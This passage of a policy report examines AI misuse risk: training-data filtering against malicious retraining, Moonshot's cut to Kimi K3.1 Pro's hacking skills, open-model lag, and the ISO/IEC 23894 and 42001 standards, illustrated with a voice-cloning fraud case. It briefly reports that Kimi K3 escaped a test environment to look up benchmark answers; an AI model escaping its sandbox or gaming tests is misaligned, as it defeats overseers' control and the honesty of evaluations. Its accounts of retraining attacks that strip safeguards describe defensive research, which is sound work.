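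The researchers found no clear loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability. This is encouraging, but the filters also removed a lot of harmless scientific text, and standard tests may not detect the knowledge lost with it. The models were also small, weak for their size and unable to hold a normal conversation, so it is still unknown how much filtering would weaken a large commercial model.

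Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining adds very little protection in computing terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, which is trivial for the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's test. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get. The benchmark questions and training documents they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. A novice might be unable to obtain it, but perhaps not a group with its own biologists, which would also need the model less.

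A more basic gap in filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information the user supplies, for example in a scientific paper. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of a forbidden subject, helped with this and worked well alongside filtering. None of the defences held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied documents. However, someone who has already found the right paper may not need much help from a model.

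The other attempts at tamper-resistant training were less successful. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent. They also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that this would make it harder to teach them correct biology later than if they had never learned the subject. It made no convincing difference and sometimes increased the models' knowledge of biology.

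They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse. If so, filtering is much better suited to preventing the misuse of models for biological weapons than for fraud, because a model that can write polite business letters already has most of the abilities needed to write a false invoice.

### What Moonshot's cut bought

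Hacking lies somewhere in between, since it takes specialised knowledge but also draws on ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried filtering in this area on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model people wanted to use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

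Moonshot compared the models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. As an illustration, the last column below shows how often an attack would work if it had to exploit five flaws in a row, each as hard as those in the test, without retries.

| Model | Flaws exploited | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 46% |
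| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cut | 90.5% | 61% |

Without the cut, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. The cut reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The difference would hardly matter to a criminal who needs only one way into a company. It matters more in a long attack, where any failure can end the attempt, but real attackers can usually try again or choose another flaw, and they can also use DeepSeek's model.

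The cut made a difference by Moonshot's own standard, since K3.1 Pro scored below an existing open model on this test instead of nearly five points above it. But the scores don't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill, and the findings of O'Brien and colleagues may not apply to a model this large. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the class of 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times the size of their models.

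Tests by AISI make the cut look even less useful. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Anthropic restricts access to it. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each success cost about $42.

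Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and nobody was defending these networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. But even with the cut, K3.1 Pro seems to have extended what open models can do in long attacks, which Moonshot wanted to avoid.

Moonshot also staged the release. K3.1 Pro was available through the company's own apps and API from 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November. NIST recommends staged release, but twelve days is a short time to find a serious problem. Moonshot had allowed about as long for K3, which it released on 16 July with plans to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. That was misbehaviour by the model, not misuse, but an equally serious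 misuse problem could also come to light after the date planned for publishing the weights.

### The dispute over release

People who want tighter limits on open weights point out that a developer cannot undo a release if it has underestimated a model's danger. If it overestimates the danger and keeps the model closed, it can still publish the weights later. This is a good reason to delay when the evidence is poor, though people who would have used the model well must go without it in the meantime.

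In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes users such as a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. AISI, which is concerned about misuse, also lists private hosting, lower cost and a stable model that no provider can change or retire as benefits of downloadable weights. Some of its own safety research, such as *Deep Ignorance*, requires access to weights.

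Open models can help defenders too. A bank can search its own code for flaws without sending the code to another company. Access to a closed model can also end for reasons unrelated to the customer. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. After that, a hospital's security team in Nairobi could not rely on Mythos, but both the team and the hospital's attackers can download K3.1 Pro.

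Supporters of open release also cite marginal risk, which again depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro may add little risk compared with DeepSeek's open model. It also adds little ability compared with Mythos 5, but it comes without the restrictions, and most criminals never had access to Mythos 5. The better closed developers get at stopping misuse, the more risk an equally capable open model adds. Supporters who argue that open models add little risk over closed ones are therefore assuming that the closed models' safeguards don't work very well.

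That assumption was reasonable for much of 2025. It is weaker for models such as Mythos 5, where Anthropic controls who has any access. The argument from other open models is stronger, but Wallace and colleagues identified a flaw in it, which is that every developer can use it in turn.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's developers fix 100 a month. If an open model can find the same flaws ten months later, all of them will have been fixed. With a lag of seven months, 300 will remain, and with a lag of four months, 600 will.

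Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with what people measure. AISI and Barry measure hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The research group Epoch AI combines many general benchmarks, while Mozilla measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a closed model achieves a score to when an open model first matches it. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

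| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Broadly unchanged |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
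| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public ones, 8–10 on private ones |

The low figures may understate how far open models lag. Developers can train models to do well on public test questions, deliberately or not, which would explain why the lag is longer on private ones. AISI's tests are harder to prepare for, and the lag on them is still well under a year.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Critical for hacking. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models would match it between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks open models will probably match today's closed frontier in 2027. AISI is more cautious about extrapolating. It warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in the spring, although K3.1 Pro has since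 repeated at least part of them.

A few months help only if defenders use them, and even a published fix can be dangerous until users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Software makers can shorten that delay, which would protect people from attacks using closed and open models alike.

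AISI's estimates don't cover biology, where the same lag would probably help defenders less, because a new vaccine takes months or years while a browser maker can update millions of users in a day. The case for filtering training data, testing a maliciously retrained version of the model, and withholding the weights if the result is close to the limit is therefore stronger for biology. For hacking, withholding one model's weights does little once another open model can do the same work, and fixing software flaws faster is likely to help more.

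## ISO/IEC 23894: guidance on AI risk management

ISO/IEC 23894 is an international standard on managing the risks of AI. It is for any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI, so the developer of an open-weight model and a company that downloads the model can both follow it. ISO/IEC (2023) published it in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the committee did most of its work before general-purpose chatbots became popular. It contains advice on what organisations "should" do but no requirements, so they cannot be certified against it.

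### What the standard adds to ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894 has the same clause structure as ISO 31000, the general guidance on risk management, and adds advice on AI where the committee thought it was necessary. Of the 12 sub-clauses on setting up risk management within an organisation, eight consist of a single sentence that refers the reader to ISO 31000. Three of the eight general principles also have no extra guidance for AI. A company therefore needs ISO 31000 as well as ISO/IEC 23894, which is 26 pages long and costs 155 Swiss francs.

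Most of the additions concern how AI differs from older technology. Some systems keep changing as they learn, there may be little past experience to draw on, and the effects can reach people the developer never considered.

The standard also has three annexes. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, the objectives in Annex A are accountability, AI expertise, availability and quality of data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. A company can ask what might prevent it from achieving each one. Annex B lists seven risk sources. Annex C gives an example of how the steps of risk management fit the stages of an AI system's life, from the first idea to retirement.

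### Whether malicious use is a risk source

Malicious use is not one of the seven risk sources in Annex B. The last column of the table below shows the closest connection to misuse that a developer might find.

| Risk source | What it covers | Closest connection to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Situations the developer can't fully foresee | Criminals may use the system in unexpected ways |
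| Lack of transparency and explainability | Too little information about the system or the reasons for its decisions | Customers may not know how weak the safeguards are |
| Level of automation | Automated decisions, and handing control back to a person | A person may step in too late to stop an attack |
| Machine learning | Poor data, tampering with data, and systems that keep learning | Attackers can corrupt a model's training data |
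| System hardware | Faulty parts, network errors and limited computing power | None |
| System life cycle | Poor design or testing, and reuse in an unsuitable setting | Someone may use the system for a purpose it wasn't built for |
| Technology readiness | Little experience with immature technology | Nobody may know yet how criminals will use a new ability |

Data tampering involves a malicious person, but one who attacks the model instead of using it to attack someone else. Reuse seems closer to misuse. In Annex B's example, someone takes a system that identifies faces in social network photos and uses it to look for criminal suspects in surveillance footage. The problem is that the system isn't accurate enough for this new use.

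Most of the risk sources in Annex B are reasons an AI system might work badly, and reducing them can also make the system more useful for misuse. For example, a developer that makes its voice model more accurate and reliable reduces several of the risks in Annex B, but also makes the model better for a fraudster who wants to impersonate people.

The list in Annex B is not meant to be complete, and a developer can add malicious use to it. Annex A includes safety and security among its objectives, which might also lead a careful developer to the subject. But a developer who used Annex B as a checklist could complete it without considering malicious use.

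### A voice model used to impersonate executives

Suppose a developer sells a model that can copy a person's voice from a short recording. Its customers make audiobooks, dub films and help people who have lost the ability to speak. A fraudster gives the model a recording of a chief financial officer speaking on a public investor call. He then phones the officer's company and, in the officer's voice, tells an accounts clerk to pay an urgent invoice. The fraudster is one of the developer's customers, but the clerk, the officer and their employer are not.

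The developer starts with the scope and context of its work. It should consider the law, trends in the technology, its contracts and how customers will get access to the model. It should also list all the places where it develops or uses AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition, has the same text and warns that AI can affect outsiders whom the developer had not considered, including other parts of society. Companies should discuss harms and benefits with outside groups, which gives the developer a good reason to talk to banks and finance departments before it releases the model. However, the scope is supposed to reflect the system's purpose, which here is to make audiobooks and dub films. A developer that thought only about its intended customers could complete this step without mentioning fraud.

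The next step is to set risk criteria, which determine how much risk is too much. The governing body, usually the board, decides on the company's overall appetite for risk and leaves management to assess and treat each risk. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that companies can also consider their capacity to mitigate AI risks. A developer with one fraud investigator would have reason to accept less risk than a developer with 50. The clerk's employer may be able to give its opinion on the limit but has no vote.

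ISO/IEC 23894 takes some account of harm to outsiders. The developer should consider how its system affects stakeholders, including their privacy, security and human rights, and the general principles refer to risks to "the organization, individuals and societies". But the standard takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, which defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives. It has no rule on how much weight to give outsiders' losses relative to the developer's profit.

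The developer then identifies the risks. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), which is identical to the international standard, divides this step into five parts in its table of contents. The right-hand column shows how each part applies to the voice model.

| Part of identification | What the developer might write down |
|---|---|
| Assets and their value | Its model and reputation, the officer's voice, the employer's money |
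| Risk sources | Criminals with access to the model, which the developer has to add to the Annex B list |
| Potential events and outcomes | The clerk believes the caller and makes the payment |
| Controls | The developer's terms of use, and any rule at the employer about calling back before a payment |
| Consequences | The employer loses money, the clerk may lose a job, and staff stop trusting real calls |

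These entries cover much of what NIST asks for in a threat profile. But the five parts don't cover who the attacker is or how they would use the model, so the developer has to think of those questions itself. The answers matter because a fraudster who already sounds like the officer gains little from the model, while one who doesn't speak the clerk's language could gain a lot.

In the analysis step, the developer estimates how serious and how likely the consequences are. ISO and IEC acknowledge two difficulties that apply to voice fraud. Past data may be limited because AI is new, and contracts or intellectual property rights may prevent a developer from following what customers do with its system. A company that lost money to someone impersonating an executive may prefer not to tell anyone, and a call centre that uses the model may not be free to share its recordings. The developer should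 track later uses where it can and otherwise take the restrictions into account.

Suppose a developer's analysts estimate that the model will lead to 50 successful frauds a year, each costing the victim $200,000. Outsiders would lose $10 million a year, but the developer expects to spend only $300,000 on the resulting complaints and lawsuits.

The developer now compares these estimates with its criteria and decides what to do. It could require customers to prove that a speaker has agreed to the copy, for example by having the speaker read out a random sentence. Suppose this check costs $2 million a year and prevents 80% of the frauds.

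| | Saved by the check each year | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the developer's losses | $0.24 million | $2 million | $1.76 million worse off |
| Counting only outsiders' losses | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million better off |
| Counting both | $8.24 million | $2 million | $6.24 million better off |

A board would introduce the check if it counted everyone's losses, but reject it if it counted only the developer's. Counting only the developer's losses would arguably ignore the advice to consider individuals and society. But the board sets the limit itself, so a critic couldn't point to one in the standard that the board had exceeded.

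The choice of treatment raises the same problem. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can avoid a risk, remove its source, make the harm less likely or less serious, share the risk with others, or accept it. The voice developer could stop offering copied voices, add the consent check, or limit what new accounts can do. It could also buy insurance against lawsuits, which might be a sensible way to treat the risk to its finances but would not stop the fraudster from making the same call again.

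After release, the developer should look for risks it missed, follow new research and changes in how people use AI, and share what it learns with the rest of the company. It might find that fraudsters prefer recordings from investor calls, and could then add extra checks for them. The process also includes recording and reporting, but all of the guidance is voluntary, so the developer has no deadline for acting on a fraud and no duty to warn the officer's employer.

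### The proposal for generative AI

In April 2024, China's national standards body proposed a new document to address some of these gaps, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). It covers AI that produces new content, such as text, images or sound. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to such systems and gives too little detail on how to assess consequences and likelihood. The new document, now numbered ISO/IEC TS 25568, is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO often uses for subjects that are still developing. It would use the same process as ISO/IEC 23894 and supplement that standard rather than replace it.

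An outline that ISO circulated in June 2024 names malicious use as a risk source. Its examples are producing malware cheaply, helping hackers, and deceiving people on a scale that affects society. One proposed objective is to avoid catastrophic threats from AI-generated knowledge, such as easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The outline also mentions that systems trained on personal data can fabricate people's likenesses for malicious use. A developer of voice software would find this risk much more easily in the outline than in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894.

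The outline also lists "unreasonable accountability of stakeholders" as a risk source. According to the outline, malicious users are hard to manage at the model level, and the companies that provide platforms, products and services have to manage them. It is therefore "unreasonable" to hold any single party accountable for what malicious users do.

This is partly right, because no one company controls all the safeguards in the voice case. A platform can check who its customers are, a bank can delay an unusual payment, and the employer can require staff to call back before they send money. But several parties can be accountable for different steps, and the outline's list of responsible parties is too narrow. For malicious use, it names AI providers and regulators but not the developers of foundation models. A developer that hosts its own model would probably count as a provider, but one that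 only publishes weights might not, even though it decides whether to filter the training data and whether to publish at all. The proposed project leader had an email address at Alibaba, which develops models and would be affected by how the document divides responsibility.

The outline was also far from finished. Its sections on consequences, likelihood, treatment and controls contained only headings, so it did not yet provide the detail that, according to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894 lacked.

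The committee has since written a fuller draft. ISO/IEC records that a study or ballot of this committee draft began on 8 May 2026, almost nine months later than planned, and ISO still lists the project at that stage (30.20). The committee may have changed a lot in the draft in the two years after the outline, including the passages on malicious use and accountability. The original plan was to publish in January 2027, but publication would move to about October 2027 if the remaining work takes as long as the proposal allowed.

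### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to add the missing detail. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt what they call the "generic voluntary guidance" in ISO/IEC 23894 and in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is broader than NIST's draft on misuse. Their profile, a version of this guidance for developers of general-purpose models, contains practices for identifying, analysing and mitigating the models' risks. Companies can use it alongside the two original documents.

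The latest version appears to be 1.1. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls it the first annual update, but there is no sign of a second. A more detailed guide needs more frequent revision, which a small university team may find hard to keep up.

The profile is also voluntary, so it can't settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, a Tech Policy Press article by the Berkeley team that wrote the profile, calls for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal requirement for developers to follow them, and regulators with enough power and money to enforce them. These measures could stop the voice developer's board from leaving the clerk's employer out of its calculation, but somebody would still have to decide where to set the limit.

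### The case for generic guidance

The main argument for a general standard is that very different organisations can use it. OECD's *Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026) notes that any organisation can adapt the guidance to its own situation. A hospital that buys appointment-scheduling software needs to know who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails, but doesn't need a long section on malware. Many companies also have staff who already know the underlying method, ISO 31000, which Peter Deussen described as "well accepted in industry" in a presentation at an ISO/IEC workshop in November 2022. A voice developer that already uses ISO 31000 to manage the risks of fires and lawsuits can add AI without setting up a separate system.

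General advice also stays current longer than specific examples. The 2024 outline contrasts generative AI, which can help hackers produce malware, with older AI that could only improve existing code. By 2026, models could carry out most of the work in a real espionage campaign, so a developer that relied on the outline's examples would underestimate the danger. The advice in ISO/IEC 23894 to watch for new uses and new kinds of user is still sound, but it is vague enough that a company could follow it with minimal effort, such as by assigning one employee to read the news.

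These arguments support keeping the process general, but they don't justify leaving malicious use out of Annex B. The annex is already quite specific in places, such as its hardware entry, which includes memory errors caused by high-energy radiation. A short entry on people who use a working system to harm others would be relevant to far more organisations, and it would not need to name models or attack types that might soon be out of date.

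## ISO/IEC 42001: controls an organisation can be certified against

The voice developer's board could follow ISO/IEC 23894 and still give very little weight to fraud, because that standard contains only advice. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an outside auditor can check, but they cover how the company manages its AI work and do not specify how safe its models must be.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, is for any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition under the same title in 2024. CEN approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026, according to the European edition. This approval alone doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and European standards bodies are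 writing a separate standard on quality management.

### How the standard works

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top managers then set an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company plans how to deal with risks, provides staff and money, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. If an internal audit found that staff had ignored fraud alerts for a month, the company would have to deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check that the fix worked.

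Most of the decisions about misuse come under clause 6, on planning. The company sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and chooses controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, so the term means much the same as "mitigation measure". Annex A lists 38 reference controls, and the company compares its choices with them to check that it hasn't missed any necessary controls. Management then approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

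The company records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. It can leave out an Annex A control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, and it can add controls of its own. It can't use the Statement to opt out of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control. A company must consider this guidance, but it doesn't have to justify in the Statement any parts it chooses not to follow. This matters here because the word "misuse" appears several times in the guidance but in none of the 38 controls.

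### Where misuse comes in

The main provision, clause 6.1.4, requires an organisation to assess how a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. Under clause 8.4, it must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

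The standard's guidance on societal impacts advises companies to analyse how "actors can misuse AI systems" and mentions deepfakes and election interference. Because the standard's definitions don't include "foreseeable misuse", a company might consider only customers who misunderstand the instructions, but that would be hard to defend given this guidance.

ISO/IEC 42001 repeats a shorter version of the list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894, and its clause 6.1.4 fills part of the gap in that standard. The company also has to assess how its risks could affect individuals and societies as well as itself, and a note allows it to use the product-safety definition of risk from Guide 51. But the company sets its own risk criteria, so it decides how much weight to give harm to people outside it.

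| Group of controls | Number | Subject | Connection to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing and reviewing an AI policy | None specific |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Responsibilities and a way to report concerns | Staff can report that the company is neglecting misuse |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computers and staff | The records can show whether the company has safety and security experts |
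| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on people and society | The guidance covers foreseeable misuse, including deliberate harm |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, release, monitoring and logs | The guidance covers unexpected uses and theft of the model |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Sources, quality and preparation of data | None specific |
| A.8 Information | 4 | Information for users and others, and incident plans | Outsiders can report harm |
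| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use of AI by the organisation | Mainly misuse by the organisation's own staff |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities | The developer can tell customers about risks |

The life-cycle controls in A.6 mostly aim to make a system work as intended. The guidance on testing recommends considering how well the test data represent the intended use, and the guidance on monitoring focuses on errors and declining performance. Neither would necessarily reveal a problem with the voice model, because the model works without error when a fraudster uses it to imitate a finance chief. One item in the monitoring guidance advises companies to consider whether unanticipated uses are appropriate, but gives no advice on finding or stopping them.

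Control A.6.2.8 requires a company to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the date and time of each use and any outputs outside the normal range. It doesn't require the company to store whole conversations, so a developer with "zero data retention" customers could conform and still lack the records that investigators need. The guidance also covers only systems that the company itself deploys, which excludes private copies of an open-weight model.

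The controls in A.8 are more useful to victims. A.8.3 requires a way for "interested parties", a term defined to include anyone the company's activities can affect, to report adverse impacts. The finance chief could therefore report a copied voice without being a customer. A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but in this case the user is the fraudster. Whether the company has to warn the finance chief's employer depends mainly on the law and the company's contracts.

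Control A.10.4 concerns customers' needs and expectations. According to the guidance, a developer can deal with a risk by giving customers the information they need to manage it themselves. Such information could help a film studio protect its account from thieves, but it doesn't help when customers themselves use the system to commit crimes.

### Why the controls on use don't cover most abuse by outsiders

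A.9, "Use of AI systems", covers the organisation's own use of AI rather than abuse by customers. Its stated objective is to ensure that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly". Control A.9.2 requires a process for responsible use, and the examples in the guidance are approvals, costs and rules for choosing suppliers. A.9.3 requires the organisation to set objectives for its use of AI, such as fairness and safety.

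Control A.9.4 is less clear. It requires the organisation to ensure that "the AI system is used according to the intended uses", but does not specify whose use this covers. If it included every customer's use, a developer with millions of users could hardly ever conform. The guidance points to a narrower reading, since it concerns following the system's instructions, monitoring its operation and passing on concerns to suppliers.

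A.9 applies to the case of the nurse who pasted patients' records into a chatbot against the hospital's rules. If the hospital were certified, an auditor could ask what staff may use the chatbot for and how the hospital checks this. The case of the user who asked the same chatbot how to poison a relative is mainly the developer's responsibility, under clause 6.1.4 and the controls in A.5, A.6 and A.8.

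### A Statement of Applicability for the voice model

Suppose the voice developer has decided to require proof that each speaker agreed to have their voice copied. Its Statement of Applicability might include the following entries about misuse by customers. A real Statement would cover all 38 controls.

| Control | What the developer writes | What an auditor might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Effects on individuals | Included, because a copied voice can deceive a clerk | The impact assessment, and proof that the risk assessment took it into account |
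| A.5.5 Effects on society | Included, because people may stop trusting real calls | The impact assessment and any advice from experts |
| A.6.2.4 Testing | Included, because people may try to fool the consent check | The test plan, the pass mark and the results |
| A.6.2.6 Monitoring | Included, because an account that copies many voices may belong to a fraudster | A sample of alerts and what staff did about each one |
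| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Included, because investigators need to trace recordings to accounts | Logs from days that the auditor picks |
| A.8.3 Reports from outside | Included, because most victims are not customers | Reports from the past year and the developer's replies |
| A.9.4 Intended use | Included for the developer's own staff | Staff rules and records of internal use |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Excluded, because the developer buys no outside services | Invoices, since a bill from an identity-checking firm would contradict this entry |
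| A.10.4 Customers | Included, because customers need to protect their accounts | Contracts and instructions |
| Consent check | Added by the developer, because Annex A has no such control | Consent recordings for a sample of copied voices |

The auditor would also need records of risk assessments, internal audits, management reviews, corrective actions and management's approval of the residual risk. These records make it harder for a company to invent a process just before an audit, and they can show who knew about a problem and when.

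A hypothetical rival to this developer sells an equally good voice model. Each model would lead to 50 frauds and $10 million in losses a year without a consent check. The first developer's check reduces this to ten frauds and $2 million. The rival has no check, but it prohibits impersonation in its terms of use, reads complaints and bans fraudsters after the fact. Its managers review the estimate of 50 frauds and accept it.

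Both companies could conform to the standard, because each has assessed foreseeable misuse, set criteria, chosen controls, recorded its reasons and obtained management's approval. The consent check isn't in Annex A, so the rival wouldn't normally have to explain why it doesn't have one. An auditor could object if the rival's assessment left out the victims, if nobody read the complaints, or if management had set a limit of 20 frauds and then ignored it. The rival would also have to take account of any law that required speakers' consent. The standard itself contains no figure that an auditor could compare with the 50 frauds.

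The developer with better safeguards could end up with more to correct than its rival. If its check prevented 60% of frauds instead of the planned 80%, there would be 20 frauds a year. Clause 8.3 requires a company to review measures that don't work as planned, so an auditor could record a nonconformity if the developer did nothing. The rival would have nothing to review, because it expected 50 frauds and got 50.

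### Which developers hold certificates

Several frontier developers and large cloud companies report certification but describe its scope differently. The scopes below come from Anthropic (2025), OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, Microsoft, and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Company | Stated scope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system", with no list of products in the announcement |
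| OpenAI | Its AI models and its products for individuals and companies, both as their producer and as their provider |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Microsoft also lists Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| Amazon | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

Amazon announced its certificate in November 2024, and Google Cloud followed a month later, according to Manfra (2024). Anthropic received its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, a certification company accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certification but doesn't state its scope either. Anthropic makes the certificate available in its online Trust Center.

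OpenAI's certification status is less clear. Its security page shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but doesn't name the certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists the standards that apply to each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* mentions only security and privacy certificates. Both may omit the standard because they are mainly about security and privacy.

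A company chooses which of its activities fall within the scope of certification. If it includes only one division, that division counts as the "organization" under the standard, and the division's leaders count as "top management". A company could certify the division that sells a chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains the model and decides whether to publish its weights. The auditor would still check how the division manages the laboratory as a supplier, but would not directly audit the laboratory's decisions.

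Two standards from 2025 support certification. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, including when to do them and how to document them. It could help the voice developer carry out clause 6.1.4 in more detail, but it contains no requirements for certification. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules, including rules on auditors' competence, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies. Better auditors should notice more weaknesses in a company's process, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't set a minimum level of protection against misuse. Amazon, Google Cloud and Anthropic all received their first certificates before it was published.

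### The case for certification

The greatest strength of ISO/IEC 42001 is its breadth. Frontier developers' safety frameworks focus on catastrophes and have no thresholds for fraud or sexual images of real people, but the assessment required by Clause 6.1.4 is not limited to catastrophes. If xAI had been following the standard when it gave all Grok users tools to edit photos, it would have had to assess how the tools could foreseeably be misused, because they were a significant change. An assessment would not have guaranteed a good filter, but it would have made the problem much harder to overlook.

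Certification also involves repeated audits by an outside body. AWS had its first follow-up audit a year after it announced its certificate. Regular audits are useful for managing misuse risk because criminals keep changing their methods. Under the standard, employees also have a way to raise concerns, and the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. Whistleblower protection was one of the eight priority measures in the expert survey by Uuk and colleagues.

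ISO argues that the standard helps companies meet regulatory requirements and earn the trust of the people they deal with. NIST has matched the standard's final draft, clause by clause, to its own AI Risk Management Framework, so a company can use much of the same evidence for both. A small customer that can't inspect a developer's processes can at least ask for a certificate.

### The case against certification

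An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a product is safe. Google Cloud notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks, but even an excellent framework doesn't show how often the company's classifiers miss a dangerous request. Measuring that takes red-teaming, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specifically require.

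Auditors also check only samples. Suppose 100 of the voice developer's 10,000 copied voices have no consent recording. An auditor who picks 40 voices at random has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 100 (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2021), which covers Google's quality management under a different ISO standard, disclaims any "assurance on the performance of the organization" because of the limits of sampling, and the same limits apply to samples in an AI audit.

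The published audit results are hard to interpret, because a clean result could mean either that a company runs its processes very well or that the audit was undemanding. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's 2026 audit found no failures to conform and nothing to improve. AWS's follow-up audit had no findings either. Certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they audit, and Gipiškis and colleagues list auditors' financial ties to developers as a risk source.

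These results don't show whether certification reduces misuse. Hackers used Claude Code for espionage in September 2025, eight months after Anthropic received its certificate. The standard doesn't require a company to prevent all misuse, so this doesn't mean Anthropic failed to conform. Anthropic's response included banning accounts and improving its classifiers. The standard encourages this kind of correction, but Anthropic might have done the same without a certificate. A useful study would compare misuse before and after certification at several companies, and account for the possibility that companies with better safeguards are more likely to seek a certificate.

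Customers could learn much more from the Statement of Applicability and the company's criteria for acceptable risk. With those documents, the clerk's employer could see that one voice developer checks consent and the other accepts 50 frauds a year. But the standard requires companies to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so each company can decide how much to disclose.

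## The European Union's draft risk standard and code of practice

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets its own limit for acceptable risk and can keep most of its reasoning private. The EU's AI Act also lets companies set many of their own limits, but a regulator can ask the developers of the most advanced models to justify theirs, and can fine developers that break the rules.

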